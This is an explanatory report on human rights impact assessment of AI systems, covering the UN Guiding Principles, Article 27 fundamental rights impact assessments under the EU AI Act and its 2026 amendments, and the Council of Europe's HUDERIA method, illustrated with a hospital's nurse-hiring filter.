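# Assessing AI risk from a human rights standpoint, and how this differs from commercial and safety-based risk frameworks

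## What it means to assess AI risk as a risk to human rights

A human rights assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured study of how the system could affect people's rights, whether those effects are justifiable, and what the people affected can do if something goes wrong. In this report, "rights assessment" covers human rights impact assessments, the fundamental rights impact assessments used in the European Union (EU), and similar studies. Organisations also use commercial frameworks, which measure risk by its effect on their own objectives, such as income, reputation and legal compliance, and safety frameworks, which deal with injury, malfunction and, for the most capable AI models, dangerous capabilities.

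Suppose a public hospital buys software that scores job applications from nurses and shows recruiters only the top fifth. The hospital's finance director will want to know whether the filter saves money and whether it could bring a lawsuit. A safety engineer will want to know how often it fails, and whether an unqualified nurse could get through and injure a patient. Someone carrying out a rights assessment starts with the applicants, and asks whether the filter rejects people because of their ethnicity, age or disability, whether it uses private information that the hospital has no good reason to use, and whether a rejected nurse can find out what happened and challenge it. The UN Global Compact, a United Nations initiative on responsible business, cites a 2025 University of Melbourne study which found that AI hiring systems create serious risks of discrimination against marginalised groups.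 A filter that violates applicants' rights could still satisfy both the finance director and the engineer, because applicants who never learn why they were rejected may never sue, and a rejection causes no physical injury.

### Human rights and who must respect them

Human rights are entitlements that every person has under international law, whatever their nationality, sex, ethnic origin, religion or other status. The basic list comes from three documents that lawyers call the International Bill of Human Rights: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and two treaties of 1966 that turned it into binding law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) includes the rights to life, privacy, a fair trial and freedom of expression. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes the rights to work, health, education and social security.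 The EU has its own list, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the term in EU law is "fundamental rights".

A rights-holder is anyone whose rights an AI system may affect, whether or not they use it. The hospital's recruiters use the filter, but the applicants have the most to lose, because it can affect rights such as those to work, privacy and equal treatment. One system often affects several rights, and some are easy to miss. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives the example of companion robots for schoolchildren. The values such a robot suggests to a child could affect the right to education, the rights of the child, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

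States carry the main legal duties, which lawyers divide into three. A state must respect rights by not interfering with them; protect people against abuse by others, including companies; and fulfil rights by taking positive steps so that people can enjoy them. A public hospital that discriminates through its hiring software breaches the duty to respect, while a government that lets private employers do the same without investigating or offering redress may breach the duty to protect. Chatham House, a British policy institute, concludes that governments cannot wait to see how AI develops before they act. They already have reason to examine their own systems. Chatham House reports that when the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, six failed its requirements on matters such as privacy, bias and governance.

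Unlike states, companies generally have no direct legal obligations under human rights treaties. A court can hold a software vendor liable for discrimination only to the extent that national law provides for it.

### Absolute and qualified rights

A few rights are absolute, meaning that no state may limit them for any reason. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Permissible limitations on rights* (2013) lists five from the ICCPR: freedom from torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, freedom from slavery and servitude, freedom from imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract, freedom from retrospective criminal laws, and the right to recognition as a person before the law. *Limitations permitted by human rights law* (2018), a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, cites the UN convention against torture, under which "no exceptional circumstances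 whatsoever", including war and public emergency, can justify torture. A government therefore could not defend software that helps interrogators torture prisoners by showing that the software had prevented attacks.

Most rights are qualified, meaning that a state may limit them under certain conditions. The law must provide for the limit, the reason must be one that the right allows, and the measure must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Courts assess the last condition with the proportionality test, which requires a limit to have a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for achieving it, and do no more harm than good.

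Privacy is a qualified right. Article 17 of the ICCPR prohibits "arbitrary" interference with it, and UNODC explains that "arbitrary" covers unfairness, unpredictability and a lack of due process as well as illegality. So the hospital can hardly defend its filter merely by citing a statute that permits automated screening. It could easily justify checking that an applicant holds a nursing licence, because it has to know this and has few less intrusive ways of finding out. It would have much more difficulty justifying a search through years of an applicant's social media posts for signs of a difficult personality.

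An assessor who finds that a project threatens an absolute right can therefore only look for a way to remove the threat or advise against the project. If the right is qualified, the assessment has a further stage, in which the organisation must justify interfering with it.

### The UN Guiding Principles and due diligence

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the standard that brought human rights thinking into companies. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and the UN's special representative on the subject, spent six years on research and consultation before presenting the 31 principles. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, endorsed them in June 2011. They rest on three pillars: the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy for people whose rights a business has harmed.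 The principles create no new legal obligations, but they set an expectation for every company, of any size and in any country, that goes beyond obeying local law.

A company meets this expectation mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four parts. The company assesses its actual and potential effects on human rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its actions work, and tells people outside the company how it is dealing with the problems. It should start as early as possible, for instance before it signs a contract, and reassess those effects when it launches a product, changes a policy or enters a new market. It should also consult the people who might suffer harm or, if it cannot reach them, credible independent experts. Past harm should be remedied, and possible future harm should be prevented or at least mitigated, meaning made less likely or less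 severe.

How much a company must do depends on its part in the harm. The United Nations guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), describes three possibilities. A restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers causes the harm itself. An internet company that hands user data to a government, which then prosecutes dissidents, contributes to it. A clothing retailer whose supplier secretly passes embroidery on to child workers is linked to the harm through a business relationship, but may not have contributed to it. Companies that cause or contribute to harm should stop doing so and help put it right. A company that is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has over the business responsible. This matters for AI because one firm often builds a system and another uses it, so the hospital and its vendor could each have a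 part in the same unfair rejection.

Due diligence can change an AI product before its release. The National Academies' *How to Conduct a Human Rights Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records an example that Lindsey Andersen of BSR, an organisation that advises companies on human rights, described at a symposium. BSR assessed a Google tool that recognises celebrities in images and video while Google was still developing it for release in 2019. BSR found that the tool could invade the privacy of people who had not consented, help governments censor content, and expose celebrities to threats. Children were a particular concern because they cannot give consent on their own. Google then limited the tool to professionally filmed media, narrowed its definition of a celebrity to people whose main profession involves voluntarily being in the public eye, let celebrities opt out, and began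 to screen customers. Andersen said these changes lowered the risks significantly, though her own organisation did the assessment.

### What makes an impact severe

Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company that finds more problems than it can tackle at once should first address the most severe impacts and those that delay would make irreversible. Severity depends on scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it. Scope is how many people it affects, now or later. Reversibility, called "irremediable character" in the UN text, is how far those people can be restored to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts towards reversibility only to the extent that it helps restore them to that position.

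An impact can be severe on one component alone, although the three tend to increase together. If one hospital's filter wrongly rejects a nurse, the nurse can apply elsewhere. But if every hospital in the region buys the same filter, it will reject that nurse everywhere, along with others like them, and no payment will fully restore the lost years of a career. Delay can also make an impact harder to remedy. In the United Nations guide's example, the longer unfairly dismissed workers wait for redress, the more likely they are to have moved away in search of other jobs, and the harder it becomes to reinstate them.

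Likelihood, the chance that an impact occurs, comes second to severity. In conventional risk management the two have similar weight, and assessors often multiply them. Suppose an assessor gives wrongful imprisonment a severity of 100 and a delayed letter a severity of 1. If the chance of wrongful imprisonment is one in a thousand and the chance of a delayed letter is one in two, their scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so the letter ranks first. The Guiding Principles rule this out because they put severity first. Low likelihood alone does not justify giving a severe impact less priority, though it can help a company decide the order in which to deal with problems.

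A company also cannot make up for harm in one place by doing good in another. The guide says that human rights, unlike climate policy, have "no equivalent of a carbon off-set". For example, a vendor whose filter excludes disabled applicants cannot compensate for that harm by funding scholarships. This rule is compatible with limits on qualified rights, because the proportionality test considers a particular interference and the aim it serves, not unrelated benefits. Yet Chatham House observes that some corporate AI assessments seem to balance risks against perceived benefits, whereas due diligence would require the company to mitigate the risks.

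### From the Guiding Principles to AI

Companies were using human rights impact assessments on projects such as mines before AI became a concern, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the EU's version back to that experience. The European Parliament secured its place in the EU's AI Act. Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has its own non-binding method, HUDERIA. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) applies the same ideas to testing AI models, turning scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood into measures of how a model behaves. The UN human rights office published a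 report in June 2026 that, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, puts due diligence at the centre of states' own obligations over AI. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, which cites the Guiding Principles and calls for due diligence and impact assessment. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution on AI alone and welcomes it, but finds that it falls short in several ways.

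### The three kinds of framework compared

The table shows each kind of framework in its pure form.

| | Commercial framework | Safety framework | Rights assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts | The organisation's own. Harm to others counts when it returns as cost, legal trouble or lost reputation | Anyone whom the system could injure, up to the public at large | Every rights-holder, whether or not they use the system |
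| What assessors measure | Likelihood and size of the effect on the organisation's objectives | Likelihood and severity of injury, rates of failure, dangerous capabilities | Severity of the impact on each right, then likelihood |
| Whether gains to some can offset harm to others | Yes, if the organisation comes out ahead | Partly. Regulators accept some danger in return for a product's benefits | No. A limit on a qualified right must pass the proportionality test, and absolute rights allow no limits |
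| What would stop a project | Expected losses greater than the organisation is willing to bear | A danger that safeguards cannot bring down to an acceptable level | A breach of an absolute right, or a limit on a qualified right that fails the proportionality test |

These kinds of risk overlap in practice. An engineer who keeps unqualified nurses off the wards is protecting patients' rights to life and health, whatever the hospital calls the work. Commercial risk and risk to people also overlap more than they used to, since companies that harm people increasingly face lawsuits and lose investors or staff. Under the United Nations principles, a company may carry out due diligence within its ordinary risk management, as long as it covers risks to rights-holders as well as material risks to itself. The voluntary AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already covers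 harm to people alongside harm to organisations. *AI Harmonics* (2025) therefore overgeneralises when it describes AI risk frameworks as having so far taken an internal view, built around the organisations that supply and adopt the technology.

The EU's AI Act mixes the approaches. It is mainly product safety regulation, as Mantelero points out, and its drafters settled for "acceptable" risk, tolerating some side effects in return for the benefits of innovation. But it also covers harm to fundamental rights, as well as to health and safety. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which looks like the conventional formula. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the underlying approach puts severity first. The Act bans certain practices however low the probability of harm, including, with some exceptions, police use of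 live remote biometric identification in public places. If its drafters had multiplied severity by probability, some of the banned practices could have been rated as mild risks.

The kinds of assessment still differ in where they look for risk. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object that much discussion of AI treats risk as an objective property of the model. Responsibility then falls to the laboratories and the technical experts who evaluate their systems, and questions of rights, accountability and remedy are neglected. The hospital's filter partly supports this objection, because the same software does far more damage when rejected applicants have nowhere to complain, and testing the model alone would not reveal that. But a rights assessment cannot replace technical testing. At the symposium recorded by the National Academies, Betsy Popken of the Human Rights Center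 at the University of California, Berkeley, said that such assessments are more qualitative than quantitative, are not technical assessments, and may miss some relevant risks. Popken recommends adding them to algorithmic audits and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The hospital would still need someone to measure how often the filter wrongly rejects older or disabled nurses before anyone could judge what those errors mean for their rights.

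## Who has to assess, and when

Under the UN Guiding Principles, every company should examine its effects on human rights, but few laws require an organisation to assess a particular AI system. The main one in the EU is Article 27 of the AI Act. From 2 December 2027, it will require certain deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, do not have to carry out a FRIA, although Article 9 requires them to manage the risks of high-risk systems.

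### Which organisations Article 27 covers

Whether Article 27 applies depends on both the system and the organisation using it. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The system must be listed in Annex III, which covers high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Article 27 excludes critical infrastructure, such as software that keeps a water supply safe, and AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift.

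For most uses on the list, the duty falls only on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. Recital 96 of the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services. Every deployer, public or private, has the duty when it uses a system to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A bank therefore has to assess a system that scores loan applicants, but not one that only detects fraud. A motor insurer does not have to assess its pricing software.

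Annex III names software that filters job applications, so the public hospital with the nursing filter must carry out a FRIA. A private hospital that provides public healthcare probably must too, because Article 27 refers to the kind of organisation and does not say that the system itself must deliver the public service. A supermarket using the same filter would not have to, even though a rejected cashier could suffer the same discrimination as a rejected nurse. The supermarket would still have to tell applicants that it was using the system. It would probably also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

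A provider can exempt a listed system from Article 27 by concluding that it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a deployer can look it up. A provider cannot exempt the nursing filter this way, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it applies to deployers outside the EU if they use a system's output in the EU.

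### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 lists six elements. The right-hand column shows what the hospital might write for each.

| Required element | Example for the nursing filter |
|---|---|
| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | Recruiters will use the scores to decide whom to interview |
| How long and how often it will use the system | For every nursing vacancy over the next two years |
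| The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including older nurses, disabled nurses and those who trained abroad |
| The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | The filter may penalise gaps in employment, which disabled nurses are more likely to have |
| How the deployer will put human oversight into practice, following the instructions for use | A senior recruiter will review a sample of rejected applications and can overrule the filter |
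| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The hospital will suspend the filter, reconsider rejected applicants and name someone to handle complaints |

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment the provider has already done. This could save a group of hospitals from repeating the same assessment, but it fits awkwardly with the reason for giving the duty to deployers. Recital 93 describes them as best placed to understand how a system will be used in practice. A vendor, for example, may not know that one hospital's recruiters never look below the top fifth. A deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any of the six elements has changed, but Article 27 sets no date for a review.

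The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and send it the completed template. The deployer may be exempt from notification if the authority has allowed the system into use before the normal checks for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or the deployer to wait for a reply before using the system.

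The penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law. The AI Act sets a maximum fine for breaching certain duties, including deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not the duty to carry out the assessment under Article 27. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, but these may include fines or be limited to warnings.

### What Article 27 leaves out

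None of the six elements is a proportionality test. The hospital has to describe how it will use the filter and whom it could harm, but it does not have to explain why it needs a filter or whether a less intrusive method would work. Article 27 also does not require it to abandon the system if the risks are grave. The sixth element covers what the hospital will do once a risk has materialised, and the article does not separately require measures to prevent it. A hospital could therefore complete the assessment correctly and still violate applicants' rights. It would remain answerable under discrimination and data protection law, and under the Charter of Fundamental Rights where that applies, so a careful hospital would carry out a proportionality test anyway.

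Consultation is also optional. Article 27 does not mention it, and recital 96 says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticised the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The wording of Article 27 supports both criticisms, since most private employers are exempt and a deployer can complete the assessment without speaking to anyone the system affects.

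Article 27 does not require deployers to publish their assessments, but Article 49 makes some of the content public. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems in the EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Banks and insurers need not do this unless they act on a public authority's behalf. Registrations for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section and do not include the summary. The least information is therefore available to people dealing with the police or border guards, whom a mistake may harm more than anyone else.

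Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents that they need for their work from the market surveillance authority. An equality body investigating the nursing filter could ask for the hospital's FRIA, although a rejected nurse has no equivalent right under Article 27.

### The 2026 amendments

Deployers were originally due to start assessments on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duty by 16 months. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that EU banks welcomed the extra time.

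The amended Act also treats older systems leniently. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to systems on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds in its preamble that the concession covers later copies of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. On that reading, a bank could begin using an existing credit-scoring product in 2028 and never have to carry out a FRIA.

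According to the preamble, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national enforcement authorities were behind schedule, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. The case for delay is reasonable for FRIAs in particular, because deployers must take account of information from providers, whose own duties have also moved to the later date, and must submit a template that did not exist even in draft in August 2026. These reasons support waiting until the regulatory system is ready, but they do not explain why a product sold before the deadline should be exempt from assessment indefinitely.

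The regulation also changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Under the original wording, if a DPIA already met some of the requirements of Article 27, the FRIA had to "complement" it. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The preamble says the amendments as a whole are meant to make compliance easier without lowering protection, but gives no specific reason for this one.

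Civil society groups fear that the change will narrow assessments. A DPIA focuses on the processing of personal data, so a deployer that reuses one may pay too little attention to other rights. The hospital's DPIA might thoroughly cover how long it keeps applicants' files and who can open them, but barely mention that the filter shuts disabled nurses out of work. Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, welcomed simpler regulation, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights", in the press release for the agency's report on high-risk AI (FRA, 2025). Rautio was commenting on simplification in general, and the report's findings did not directly address the omnibus.

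The new wording does not allow a DPIA to replace the FRIA. A deployer can cross-refer to the DPIA only where it already meets a requirement, and the FRIA must still cover all six elements. Reuse could improve some assessments, because data protection law requires a DPIA to consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and Article 27 does not require this of a FRIA. The fear that DPIAs will replace FRIAs in practice is more convincing, because an organisation short of time will be tempted to paste in what it has. Whether the authority notices will depend on how closely it reads what it receives.

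### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to complete. Its AI Office, which oversees the Act at EU level, wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template follows the structure of Article 27 and guides deployers through the assessment with a series of questions. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

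A draft explanatory notice accompanying the template gives guidance on which deployers have to carry out a FRIA, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. This should help organisations whose position is unclear, such as a private clinic that treats some patients at public expense.

The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the template on one of their own systems, and said it might have to choose among the volunteers to balance sectors, sizes and countries. The comments and tests could improve the questions considerably. Mantelero had already proposed the main elements of a model template in 2024. But a template can only help deployers meet their duties under Article 27, so consulting affected people would not become a legal requirement even if the final version encouraged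 it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Unlike Article 27 of the EU AI Act, it places duties on states, which must then decide what organisations have to do. Article 16 of the Convention requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

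Article 16 is broader than Article 27 in several respects. The measures must take account of the severity and probability of potential impacts, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights a system may affect and require testing before first use. Each state must consider whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it regards as incompatible with human rights. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method is one way to carry out the assessments.

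However, the convention gives states considerable discretion. They must apply it to public authorities and to private organisations acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each state can choose between applying the convention's obligations directly and addressing the risks by other means. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security. Phrases such as "where appropriate" leave further choices to governments.

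A state must ratify the convention, not just sign it, before it is bound by Article 16. The treaty enters into force roughly three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. Readers can check whether a particular country has ratified it on the Council of Europe's list, and then look for the national law that puts Article 16 into practice. Within the EU that law is chiefly the AI Act, so the hospital would still turn to Article 27. The convention could make more difference in a country such as the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent of the AI Act.

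### Due diligence by large companies

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns parts of the UN Guiding Principles into binding law for very large companies. It requires them to look for harm to human rights in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chains, and to prevent or end it, though it does not deal specifically with AI. The original 2024 directive covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in December 2025, the thresholds rise to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and companies have until July 2029 to comply. For companies based outside the EU, the threshold is €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU.

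Even a company above the thresholds may not have to examine how its AI products affect people. The directive covers suppliers, but on the customer side it covers only businesses that distribute, transport or store products for the company. A large AI developer would have to look into the treatment of workers who label its training data, but probably not into how a hospital uses the developer's hiring software. Under the Guiding Principles, it should examine that use too.

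### The United States and South Korea

The US federal government's rules for its own use of AI have required impact assessments since 2024. In March of that year, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum that distinguished "rights-impacting" AI from "safety-impacting" AI and required agencies to assess both kinds before using them. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to look for unlawful discrimination, consult affected communities and, where practicable, let people opt out in favour of a human.

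The Trump administration replaced that memorandum with a new one in April 2025 and merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must still assess these systems before deployment and document potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. They had a year to put the new requirements in place, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in particular cases. Rights remain part of the assessment but no longer have their own category and safeguards. A federal veterans' hospital that relied on the nursing filter to choose its interviewees would probably have to assess it, while a private hospital would have no duty under the new memorandum.

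Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, businesses that provide products or services using high-impact AI must make an effort to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights in advance. High-impact AI includes systems for hiring and for screening loans. This is weaker than an obligation to carry out an assessment, but the Act also creates a commercial incentive, because it directs public bodies to give priority to products that have been assessed.

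## Describing the system and finding out whom it affects

A rights assessment begins with a description of what the system will do and a list of the people it could affect. Mistakes at this stage tend to last, because assessors cannot rate a harm nobody has listed or consult a group nobody has noticed. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

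The Council of Europe developed HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment) for this purpose, and both public bodies and companies can use it. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, and a Council of Europe committee adopted the methodology in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines that methodology with newer lists of questions and examples.

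### HUDERIA's four elements

1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** The team describes the system, looks for conditions that make harm more likely, maps the possible impacts and decides how much more work the system needs.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people whom the system may affect.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team examines each possible harm in detail and rates its severity and probability.
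4. **Mitigation plan.** The team decides how to prevent or repair the harms, preferring to avoid them rather than pay compensation afterwards.

The team should repeat the process when the system or its surroundings change. Starting with COBRA usually makes sense, but an organisation may change the order or use only some of the elements. COBRA's four steps are scoping, risk factor analysis, impact mapping, and triage.

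### Scoping

During scoping, the team records the system's purpose, main components, where and in what field the organisation will use it, how far people will intervene, and what data it relies on. It also makes a first list of the people the system may affect and notes who is responsible for each stage of the system's life. Much of this information is already in documents such as the business case. The team should include people with and without technical backgrounds.

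Describing the hospital's nursing filter as "software that helps recruiters rank applications" would be too vague. A useful description would record what data the vendor trained the filter on (such as the hospital's past hiring decisions), which parts of the application form it reads, and that recruiters see only the top fifth of applicants. That last detail changes the assessment because the software in effect rejects four out of five applicants, mostly before anyone has read their applications, even though a recruiter formally makes every appointment.

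### Risk factors

A risk factor in HUDERIA is a feature of the system or its setting that is associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not it causes the harm. The 2026 resources group these factors by whether they relate to the system's application, its design and development, or its deployment.

The application factors cover the field in which the system will operate, how many people it will reach and for how long, and whether that field has a history of discrimination. For example, a screening tool for science and technology jobs may learn from old hiring data and repeat the discrimination in it. A recruitment tool for the civil service can seriously affect people's lives even though recruitment is not a safety-critical field. The examples range in reach from a chatbot at a local charity with 60 employees to a digital identity system covering more than 50 million people. Even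 a small system can need a full assessment. The charity's chatbot tells survivors of domestic violence about their rights and about shelters, so a single wrong answer could put someone in danger.

Design factors include unrepresentative data, little experience with the technology in the same field, and flaws carried over from the process the system replaces. The choice of performance measure also matters, because overall accuracy can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Suppose 1,000 nurses apply, 50 of them disabled, and the filter misjudges 50 applications, 20 of them from disabled nurses. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, even though the filter is wrong about 40% of disabled nurses and only about 3% of everyone else.

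At the deployment stage, the team looks at how staff will use the system, including whether they are trained well enough to recognise its failures and whether they are likely to rely on it too much. It also considers the staff's own rights, since a system can subject them to excessive surveillance or stress.

A system can also be put to new uses. In one Council of Europe example, facial recognition software used to confirm people's identity is later used to pick out petty criminals at a concert. If the hospital began using its filter to choose which nurses to make redundant, it would likewise need to update or repeat the assessment.

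### Mapping rights and groups

Next, the team identifies which rights the system could affect, and whose. The 2026 resources describe 17 areas of concern, such as privacy, education, children and the environment, and give examples of AI-related risks in each. A separate list matches fields of activity with the areas likely to matter. For public-sector employment, including recruitment, it suggests six: physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality, assembly and association, labour, and health and social security.

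For each impact, the team should describe what could happen and how the effects might differ between groups. A partial map for the nursing filter might look like this.

| Who | What could happen | Rights concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled nurses | The filter marks them down for gaps in employment caused by illness | Equal treatment, work |
| Nurses who trained abroad | The filter does not recognise their qualifications | Equal treatment, work |
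| Trade union members | The filter learns to treat union posts on a CV as a bad sign | Freedom of association, work |
| All applicants | The vendor keeps their files, or nobody can explain a rejection to them | Privacy, effective remedy |
| Recruiters | Managers track how often they overrule the filter and put pressure on them | Privacy, fair working conditions |
| Patients | The filter rejects good nurses and leaves wards short of staff | Health |

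Of the groups in this table, only the recruiters use the filter. One person may also belong to several groups. An older disabled nurse who trained abroad, for example, could lose marks for age, disability and foreign training. Teams should record benefits as well as harms, because a system can discriminate by helping some groups more than others.

The lists are only a starting point. The resources describe recruitment the same way for private employers as for the public sector but suggest different areas for each. The private-sector list adds education and physical liberty, and leaves out physical and mental integrity, assembly and association, and health and social security. The resources do not explain the difference, although the same filter could do the same harm in either sector. Neither list includes justice, which covers access to remedies, so a team that only looked up "recruitment"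 could miss that the rejected nurse has nowhere to complain.

### Triage and the zero questions

The team uses triage to decide how much further work the system needs. It can stop if the system is unlikely to affect human rights, or if the team abandons the project as incompatible with them. If the team finds potentially serious impacts, it may go on to consultation and a detailed assessment. HUDERIA sets no scores or thresholds for these decisions.

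The team may also stop if the impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". The "or" is a weakness because it could let a team dismiss a grave harm merely for being improbable, which severity-first ranking is supposed to prevent. The hospital must complete a FRIA under Article 27 of the AI Act even if its triage suggests that the filter is harmless.

During triage, the team also considers what HUDERIA calls the "zero questions", which test whether the organisation should use the system at all. They cover:

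- whether existing tools or processes would solve the problem better
- whether the system would meet the organisation's needs
- whether its effects would be fair across the groups it affects
- whether the available data are good enough
- whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks
- whether someone could misuse the system or use it beyond its purpose.

These questions belong before any detailed scoring because scoring starts from the assumption that the system will be used. Suppose the hospital rates the filter's risk of discrimination as high, adds a human check and lowers the rating to medium. It still has not established that it needs a filter. If recruiters are losing days to checking nursing licences, a simple search of the official register would save that time with very little risk to anyone's rights. If the hospital is short of nurses, hiding four-fifths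 of the applicants will not help. In either case, the filter would not justify even a medium risk of discrimination.

The team should compare the filter with the existing hiring process and assess the risk that AI adds, because human recruiters discriminate too and a filter could be an improvement. It should also weigh the system's benefits against its risks. Even if the benefits are greater, the team must separately consider whether the system is incompatible with human rights.

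HUDERIA puts the zero questions after a rough first estimate of severity and probability, and invites teams to revisit these questions when they plan mitigations. The hospital would do better to ask about alternatives during scoping, before it has spent money on the project and become attached to it. HUDERIA's flexible order allows this, and its list of design risk factors already includes a question about alternatives.

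### Consulting the people affected

To decide whom to consult, a HUDERIA team looks for people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to the harm, or have little influence over the system's design and use. It also examines its members' backgrounds for blind spots, a step called positionality reflection. For example, if everyone on the hospital's team trained locally, they may not know how foreign qualifications appear on the application form, and should find someone who does. The team then sets objectives for the consultation, chooses a method that suits the participants, and consults them.

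BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) offers another way to find vulnerable groups, by looking for four sources of vulnerability. Laws may discriminate against people, society may marginalise them, circumstances such as poverty or disability may put them at a disadvantage, or they may need to stay hidden and so may not speak up for their rights. A nurse who has never told an employer about a mental illness is unlikely to describe it at a public meeting. The hospital could instead ask a patients' or disability organisation, which may know the problem well even though it is not a rights-holder itself.

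People affected by a system can tell an assessor things that do not appear in test data. The data might show how often the filter agrees with past recruiters about people who applied, but not that blind nurses gave up because the online form did not work with their screen readers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), gives the example of software that checks welfare claims for fraud. Migrant organisations can explain that a claimant's documents may not match because of language barriers or informal housing. The software may treat the mismatch as suspicious, and the claimant may then face an investigation or lose benefits. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a system of this kind.

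Consultation is meaningless if participants cannot influence the outcome. ECNL and SocietyInside's *Practical Framework for Meaningful Stakeholder Engagement in AI development* calls this "participation washing". It happens when an organisation consults after it has made its decision, gives participants too little information, or never tells them what it did with their comments. ECNL's module recommends agreeing on a shared purpose, running an open and inclusive process, and reporting back on what changed. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute for Human Rights adds in the module that the assessment team needs a mandate to advise against using the system, so that it can act on a convincing objection.

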